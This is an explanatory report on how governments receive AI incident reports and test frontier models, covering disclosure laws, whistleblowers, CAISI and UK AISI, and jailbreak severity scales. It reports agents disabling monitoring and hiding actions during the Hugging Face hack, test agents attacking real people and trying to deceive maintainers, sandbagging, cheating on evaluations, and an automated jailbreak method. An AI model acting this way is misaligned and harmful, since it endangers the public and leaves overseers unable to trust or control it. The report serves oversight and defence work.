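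Reporting can also do a developer serious harm. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His case relied partly on OpenAI's own disclosure, a month earlier, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI objects that he is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds gives opponents evidence that a less thorough competitor never produces.

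Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable, and his government set up a taskforce that will consider, among other things, whether OpenAI committed a crime. OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models on 16 September, six days after the email. It promised to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Incidents affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". There are good security reasons to let a victim repair a flaw before it becomes public, but this means the loosest deadline applies to cases in which someone outside the company has been harmed.

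### Reports that the law requires

Three laws set firmer deadlines, though only for some incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is already in force and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version brought some key definitions into line with California's but kept a much shorter deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, written before the final amendment, describes when that deadline starts. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for developers who sign it.

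| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
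| New York, RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

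California's triggers are narrow. The state defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from either of OpenAI's break-ins, so only the deception trigger could apply. It applies if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

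Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face incident fits the definition. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls and tried to hide their actions during a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deceit. The Medicare incident fits less well, since the agent was getting round the website's defences and the public accounts do not describe it deceiving OpenAI. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot use such a request to find out whether OpenAI reported either incident.

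Even if the duty had applied to the Medicare incident, it might not have helped Australia much. A 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, but the report would have gone to an office in California. That office or the attorney general may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well.

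New York's 72-hour deadline looks much stricter, but Fisher Phillips describes the clock as starting only when a developer determines that an incident occurred. If that is right, a company might argue that the clock has not started while staff are still "validating" the facts. New York's original bill would have given the state attorney general access to developers' full safety plans. Instead, the new office will oversee the law and receive developers' reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

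The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the hacking. This is presumably because the AI Act applies them to models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI built this one for internal research only.

A mandatory report may also contain very little. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to attach logs and can amend the report later. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

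Every three months by default, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those summaries could warn officials before an incident, if the developer has recognised the risk. The thresholds for incident reports are high, so officials who receive none should not conclude that nothing has gone wrong. A jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone suffers harm, such as the one Amazon reported, would not normally trigger a report in California.

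Members of the public can also use California's reporting form, but the office that receives the reports is required to review only those from developers. The attorney general's office separately invites anyone with information about such incidents to come forward, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

### Outside testers and rival companies

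After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its internal records. On 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI first went public about the attack, they published a 91-page report on how the agents had behaved and cooperated. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the warning signs of May and June, which are the most relevant evidence on whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests. Because the report is long and careful, an official could easily assume it is complete.

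Testers who work inside a company depend on it for access and risk losing future work if their findings embarrass it, though they gain influence and a reputation for rigour if their findings hold up. A government that wants an independent view should ask who chose the questions and the dates, as well as who wrote the findings.

A rival company can test a model without an invitation if the model is on sale. It can try a jailbreak and call an official within days, as Amazon did with Fable 5. It sees only the model's responses to its own prompts, and may not know whether the developer is already aware of the problem. It could also gain customers if the government restricts the competing product. Amazon's incentives were mixed, because it had invested billions in the company it was reporting on. Officials can test a rival's good faith by asking whether it ran the same prompts on its own models.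 If it did not, they have no evidence that the problem is specific to the competitor's model.

### Employees

Employees can know about a danger long before any outsider, especially in a model that the company has not released. They may be able to describe ignored warnings, name the people who made a decision and say where the records are. Each usually sees only part of the company, though, and may not know that another team has already dealt with the problem. Employees also take a large personal risk by reporting a concern. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could then lose lucrative future payouts. It adds that the company's channels for raising concerns run through its own legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

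Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Korbak's claim that OpenAI told him verbally it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her over her access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

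OpenAI says the three researchers it fired each broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies firing anyone for raising concerns. The researchers replied in an open letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. METR declined to comment on the firings. An outsider cannot tell which side is right without the internal messages and access records. The dispute may still discourage other employees from reporting concerns, because they cannot easily tell what, if anything, the three did wrong.

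Whether the law protects an employee who reports a safety concern depends heavily on whom they tell. California's SB 53 forbids a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. That list, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), does not include outside safety groups such as METR. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other rules.

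The law could apply if OpenAI punished the researchers for warning their managers about that kind of danger, but they would probably need another legal argument if it punished them for what they told METR. Neither side's public account describes the three researchers taking their concerns to a government.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The three worked on safety teams, so they may well qualify, but Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the category's limits as ambiguous. The institute adds that the protections cover only people whose employment contracts fall under California law. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, other employees can report violations of SB 53 under the state's general whistleblower law. But they lack the special protection for reporting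 a catastrophic risk when the company hasn't broken any rule.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The company may fix a problem reported this way without any government learning of it. An employee who waits for the first monthly update on an urgent concern waits about twice as long as the 15 days the developer has to report an incident.

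### Intelligence services

An intelligence service may be the only source for some facts, such as whether a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Its report to a minister may give a conclusion and a level of confidence but leave out how the service knows, to protect an informant or an intercept. If officials do not share the claim with the developer, the developer has no chance to correct it.

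Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring delays, and an agency that is wrong seldom has to admit it publicly. A minister can at least ask whether the agency observed the model being used or inferred that it was, and whether two reports that seem to agree come from the same original source.

### What an official can check within hours

An official who receives any of these reports can learn a good deal on the first day without testing the model, starting with what access the source had. Someone who ran the model or read its logs can answer detailed questions, while someone who heard about the problem from a colleague can only refer the official to that colleague. If six callers have all read the same report, their calls add no evidence beyond what it contains.

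The official also needs the exact name and version of the model, and a list of the safeguards that were on. "An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face" would have been true but of little use. Most of the hacking came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running in the test without its classifiers and with other safeguards reduced. If a government had responded by restricting the commercial version, the research model would have remained unrestricted.

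A summary cannot replace the raw record, meaning the full prompts and answers or the timestamped logs. These records can settle some questions quickly. On 20 July OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations within a day by comparing stolen credentials and the name of a server. Services Australia took five days to confirm OpenAI's claim, finishing by the second working day after its staff began checking. It also searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted.

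Finally, the official can ask whether the developer has seen the claim and how it responded. This is quick only if someone already knows whom to contact at the developer. ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian team the day after it heard of the Medicare breach, but the call it helped to arrange with the company's security staff in San Francisco was set for almost a week later. When the source is an employee, the official should first remove anything that would identify that person. If that is impossible, the official should ask the developer for a broader set of records that includes the relevant ones.

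## How governments test models in confidence

An official can question a source within hours, but testing the model itself takes longer. It also usually requires the developer's help, because only the developer can supply a model that is not yet on sale or turn off the safeguards on one already on sale. The American and British testing bodies get this help through voluntary agreements, in which the developer grants access and the testers promise to keep much of what they learn confidential.

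### From the agreement to the report

NIST, which houses CAISI, made early agreements of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and not every frontier developer had one. Such an agreement has to settle who may handle the model, how they keep it secure, what they may use it for and what they may say afterwards.

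What the testers can learn depends on their access. With only the released product, they can find out what a customer, or a criminal posing as one, could do with it. Anyone with an account can find out much the same, so a government gains little from an agreement that offers nothing more.

Developers often give UK AISI more access. They treat it as a trusted testing partner and let it disable their classifiers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Testing a model with its classifiers disabled shows roughly what an attacker would gain from a universal jailbreak or from stealing the model. It does not show how hard the safeguards are to bypass, which testers can learn only by leaving them on.

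A developer can also show the government its internal records. The Congressional Research Service says companies in the new American testing scheme may face probing questions about how they built a model, what data they trained it on and what their own red teams found. UK AISI (2026) has also attacked the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own agents to see what those systems miss, which an outsider with only a user account could not do.

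One drawback of testing before release is that the model may not be finished. When UK AISI examined Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, it tested a pre-release snapshot. If a developer keeps training a model or changes its safeguards after the test, the result describes a different version from the one people will use.

The tasks depend on the danger being tested. For hacking ability, UK AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to reach a target such as a protected piece of data. Other teams there test whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, whether it can persuade people, and whether it would sabotage safety research. The testers then have to decide what counts as success. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct will miss a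 serious mistake the agent made along the way, so somebody has to read the record of each step.

Finally, the testers write a report. The developer needs it to fix any problems they found, but may have no right to see it. Under the American order of June 2026, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Ministers or White House officials may get a summary, and the public may get a shorter one or nothing. In August 2026 the White House would not say how it would report the results of its new cyber tests or which metrics the tests used, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

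### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order that President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", but its main job stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It makes voluntary agreements with companies, evaluates their models and coordinates with other agencies. Lutnick gave it the lead on unclassified evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. That left room for a classified process elsewhere.

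No law requires CAISI to exist. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law to make it a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Until Congress passes such a law, a Commerce Secretary can presumably reshape the centre as easily as Lutnick renamed it.

UK AISI is also part of the executive and works by consent. It calls its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. It added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. A developer that dislikes a result could refuse the next test in either country, which gives both bodies a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examine.

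The two differ much more in funding. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies that UK AISI gets roughly $80 million. UK AISI and its partners have also put together £27 million for outside research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. That fund is well over CAISI's annual budget, though it is not a yearly sum.

UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and has since published dozens of evaluations, tools and studies. The Associated Press calls CAISI "tiny" and reports that people have left. A small staff matters because evaluating an agent takes a lot of labour, including building the range, watching the runs and reading transcripts that may cover hours of activity.

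The bodies have partly made up for this by sharing. They agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and exchange access, and late that year they published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, after CAISI had received its instruction to stop publishing, UK AISI posted a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Some of CAISI's work can apparently still become public through its British partner, at least when the model is Chinese.

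CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns took the job in April 2026 and lost it within days. The Associated Press says the government fired him. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says it asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A former employee of a developer has a possible conflict of interest when evaluating its models. But many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, so a government that rules them all out will have few experts to choose from.

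Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July. A department official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of the centre. He was reportedly considering candidates for the permanent post in July, but it was still vacant when the Associated Press reported on the centre on 8 November. By then the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

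According to the same report, two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry about the centre's independence, fearing that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money.

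Nobody quoted in the report claims that this has already happened to a finding. Working "informally" adds to the risk because a draft could go from the testers to the White House outside the normal chain, and an investigator might later be unable to establish who asked for a change. A formal transfer of the centre to the White House would at least make clear who was responsible.

UK AISI's independence is also limited. It answers to ministers and does joint research with some of the companies it tests, including a study with Anthropic on how attackers could corrupt training data. The best evidence of its independence is that it has published results that embarrassed its partners and itself, as it did after the July 2026 test described below. But outsiders cannot know what it has decided not to publish.

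### The executive order of 2 June 2026

A week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which sets out a second, classified route for testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security and separate from CAISI) 60 days to create a secret benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their models.

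The order does not mention CAISI, but it tells the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. This requirement was a late addition, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), in which the lobbying firm BGR compares the signed order with a draft from May. The director of the NSA consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and the Pentagon about which models count as "covered frontier models", but the order does not list Commerce for that decision.

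A model becomes "covered" if its cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the NSA sets. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it was excellent at designing biological viruses. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer may be unable to tell whether its model qualifies, but the order lets it ask the government while the model is still in development.

The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Many accounts misstate this period. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) both describe a programme for sharing models before their release to the public. The two releases can be far apart. Anthropic gave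 an early Mythos model to selected companies in April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public in June. Under the order, the government would have had access before the April release.

The order also does not clearly give the government any period of access if a developer skips the trusted partners and releases a model straight to the public. Because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, a developer that offered three days would comply with the wording. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. According to EDUCAUSE, they argued that a long review would slow product releases.

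The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them. But another section preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of these powers to require an export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports for CNN that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model.

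A developer that volunteers a model for early testing may reassure officials and avoid a sudden order like the one against Anthropic, but the testing may also give officials the finding that leads to such an order. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic episode will affect companies' willingness to take part in testing.

The research service lists other weaknesses. Major developers may stay out of the scheme, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on agencies' existing funds. Federal systems holding sensitive details about every leading model would be an attractive target for spies and criminals.

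The order also created a clearinghouse, which the White House launched as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. AI companies, banks, utilities and others use it to coordinate their search for software flaws, so that they avoid duplicating work, and to decide which flaws to fix first. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that it does not change the separate process for evaluating models.

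On 3 August a White House official said that the testing framework was final, and the next day the administration discussed it with developers. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's AI specialists at CAISI the central role in any cyber testing, the Khaleej Times reports. A developer's request for a stronger CAISI is a little surprising, but OpenAI may respect the centre's expertise or prefer a civilian body it knows to an intelligence agency.

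In the autumn Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact and put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The administration did not explain how these measures fit together. By early November it had also not explained how it would monitor what the companies did under the pact, according to the Associated Press. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if companies also run their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators. The June order leaves that question open because it covers only cyber capabilities.

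### The 122 runs of July 2026

A test by UK AISI shows what a published evaluation can contain and how a test can go wrong. In late July, UK AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one by running seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. The developers' classifiers were off, and the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools.

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed the records of all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the test's scope, aimed at real people or organisations.

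| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, the agent also tried to deceive the project's maintainers into accepting its code. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on a person being alert. The agents used the internet access that the testers had given them, and did not break out of their test environment or attack UK AISI's own systems.

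Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The nine runs were not independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If the testers had stopped the first agent immediately, the count might have been much lower.

The testers had also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope, and the testers had not told the agents to leave real people alone. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep, but it notes that some agents did so even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. The comparison between models is fair only if the faulty prompts affected all of them equally. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons,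 reports that the technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the missing safeguards and the internet access.

UK AISI also cannot say for certain when the agents understood that their targets were real, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed. If an agent believed it was in a fictional exercise, there is less reason to worry that it is deceptive, but it is just as dangerous to the person who receives its code.

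In this test, two frontier models with internet access and their classifiers off took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Officials cannot use the result to estimate how often customers' versions would do so. Governments can also learn from how the test was run, because a government laboratory exposed members of the public to these agents. UK AISI now says it will require teams to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. In September it reported that, in a simulated evaluation, GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models did.

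### What a test cannot show

The five models in the table with no bad runs have given only weak evidence that they are safe. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is large. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

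For the 44 clean runs, the bound is about 7%, but this treats five different models as one. If UK AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about nine, and for so few runs the exact formula gives an upper bound of 28%. A model whose runs were all clean could therefore have a true rate above the 21% that the testers observed for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's figure of "thousands of hours" of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards gives no bound. It does not show how many attempts were made, since one red-teamer may try fifty prompts in an hour and another may spend a week on a single idea. The attempts are also not independent, because people learn from their failures, share ideas and tend to try the same familiar tricks. Even ten thousand failed variations on one trick are little evidence about a trick nobody has thought of.

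Even if the attempts were truly independent, thousands of failures would be less reassuring than they seem. After 3,000 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be one in a thousand. At that rate, if a thousand attackers made one attempt each, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. A popular model has far more than a thousand users, and some of them will try many times.

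In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. The developers had presumably tested those systems heavily, but they could infer little from their earlier clean results about a new kind of attack.

A failed task can mislead for other reasons. Testers usually cap the computing power that an agent may use, and UK AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when it raises the cap. A model that fails under the cap might therefore succeed for a foreign intelligence service that is willing to spend more. A model could also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has tried ten methods of detecting this, in exercises where one team tries to identify which models another team has made to underperform.

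Evaluators also need to check successful results. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds a shortcut to the answer has not shown the skill the task was supposed to measure, although the ability to find shortcuts may itself be worrying.

Testers also cannot assume that an agent does not know where it is. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside one of its sealed test environments and tried to hide clues about its surroundings. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that knows it is in a government laboratory might behave better than it would in ordinary use.

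A single harmful result proves that such a result is possible, but not whether it is common, whether an unskilled person could repeat it, or whether other models can do the same.

### The price of secrecy

Confidentiality keeps criminals from learning attacks that work, and it also protects the tests. A published test loses much of its value because developers can train later models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The NSA's benchmark presumably reflects what the agency knows about hacking, including things it does not want foreign governments to learn.

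Developers want to protect their trade secrets, and they are more likely to admit problems in private. After California used OpenAI's own disclosures against it in a lawsuit, a cautious lawyer at any AI company might advise saying less. If a government publishes everything it learns under a voluntary scheme, developers may soon share little with it.

The objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't check the result, and testers make mistakes. UK AISI discovered its faulty prompts when it reviewed its own runs after a security alert. If it had instead sent ministers a secret one-page finding that a model attacks the public in a fifth of runs, they might have restricted the model without learning that some of the agents had received a broken task.

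Secrecy can also make a model look safer than it is. UK AISI writes that the "overwhelming majority" of the 122 runs went as intended, and 112 of them (92%) did. For Mythos 5 alone the figure is 79%, which readers can work out only because the institute published the number of runs for the two models involved. A summary that gave only the overall figure would have been accurate but would have hidden the most important result.

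Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for discretion and secrecy. He thinks this framing overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and he wants officials to explain their decisions in public.

Some checks are possible without full publication. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the classified evaluations before agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who can handle secrets. They do not depend on money from AI developers, so they would have no financial stake in whether a model counts as "covered". The review would take extra time and money, but the federation considers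 the cost manageable because the centres already work under contract. However, the centres depend on the government, and several have long-standing relationships with the agencies whose work they would be checking. They would therefore be better placed to catch a technical error than to resist a department that had already made its decision.

UK AISI plans to have METR, a non-governmental research organisation that examined OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face attack, review the July incident independently. When UK AISI announced this, the two organisations were still working out what the review would cover.

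## Judging how serious a reported finding is

An official learns little from a test showing that somebody got past a model's safeguards, because a determined attacker can probably do the same to any model. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by a security practitioner in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof implies that a working jailbreak always exists, though finding it may take a lot of resources. An official who restricted a model whenever someone found a jailbreak would end up restricting every model, so the official has to judge how much harm each jailbreak makes possible.

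### From a report to a judgement

Someone other than the reporter should first try to reproduce the finding. A language model's answers vary by chance, so a prompt that worked once may fail the next ten times, and testers should measure its success rate over many attempts. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported attack along with variants of it. If slightly different wording also works, blocking only the reported prompt fixes very little.

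The repeat test must use the model version and safeguards named in the report. If the developer has since added a classifier, the attack may fail, and officials could wrongly conclude that the reporter made a mistake.

Added capability is harder to judge because it depends on what the official compares the model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, calls the choice of baseline an open question. An output that looks alarming compared with search engine results can look trivial compared with the output of an open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove. For a decision about one model, the most relevant baseline is probably whatever an attacker would use if that model were unavailable.

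The official also needs to know how widely the jailbreak works. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. CNAS also asks about depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or an agent carrying out a long task. A jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer may be useless to an agent that needs fifty in a row.

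CNAS reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, UK AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic tasks within days. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if UK AISI's technique worked on only some kinds of task, but a minister who heard only the first would think the model much less secure than one who heard only the second.

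Finally, officials should ask how easily other people could find and use the technique. Using publicly documented tricks, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for less than $300 each on two of four leading models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). On the other two, including Fable 5, the same search cost more than $14,000 and found none.

The effort an attack requires can fall quickly, and a technique that once took a specialist team months may soon take a computer program a few hours. CNAS explains how UK AISI's automated attack of February 2026 works without any access to a model's inner workings. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses and scrambles the text with random noise until some versions get through. The attacker then adjusts some added wording to raise the share that gets through, while gradually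 removing the noise until the unscrambled prompts succeed.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria.

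| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do as much | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

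The criteria separate skill at hacking, which concerns capability gain, from skill at handling language models, which concerns ease of weaponisation. Capability gain is higher when the output helps experts as well as novices. It is lower when the technique produces many useless answers among the good ones, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the ones that work.

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic allows the grader to raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another, but never to lower it. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

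In an invented, harmless example, a teacher gives a class a practice program with one deliberate flaw, which the manual explains. A student asks a model to find the flaw, and a classifier blocks the request. The student rewords it as a homework question, the model points out the flaw, and the student posts the new wording online. The finding is rated CJS-0, even though the technique is public and works the first time, because the manual already contains the answer and the capability gain is therefore zero.

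If the same wording got the model to find flaws in any program, and no other tool could find them, the capability gain and the breadth would both be high. The grader would then also count how public and easy the technique is, and the result could be CJS-4. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic gives that rating to a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

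If Anthropic's comparison tests of June 2026 were right, Amazon's finding would presumably also be graded CJS-0, though results from harder tasks could change that.

The treatment of secrecy is debatable too. A jailbreak gets zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but a foreign intelligence service may have secretly found the same technique. The rating can also suddenly become out of date if the technique leaks.

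Other scales produce different ratings because they measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores techniques from 0 to 10, and 40% of the score depends on how many developers and models the technique affects. A technique that works on every model therefore scores higher, which makes sense if the concern is the whole industry. But a government deciding about one model has reason to hesitate before acting against it if the technique works on every model, since attackers could switch to another.

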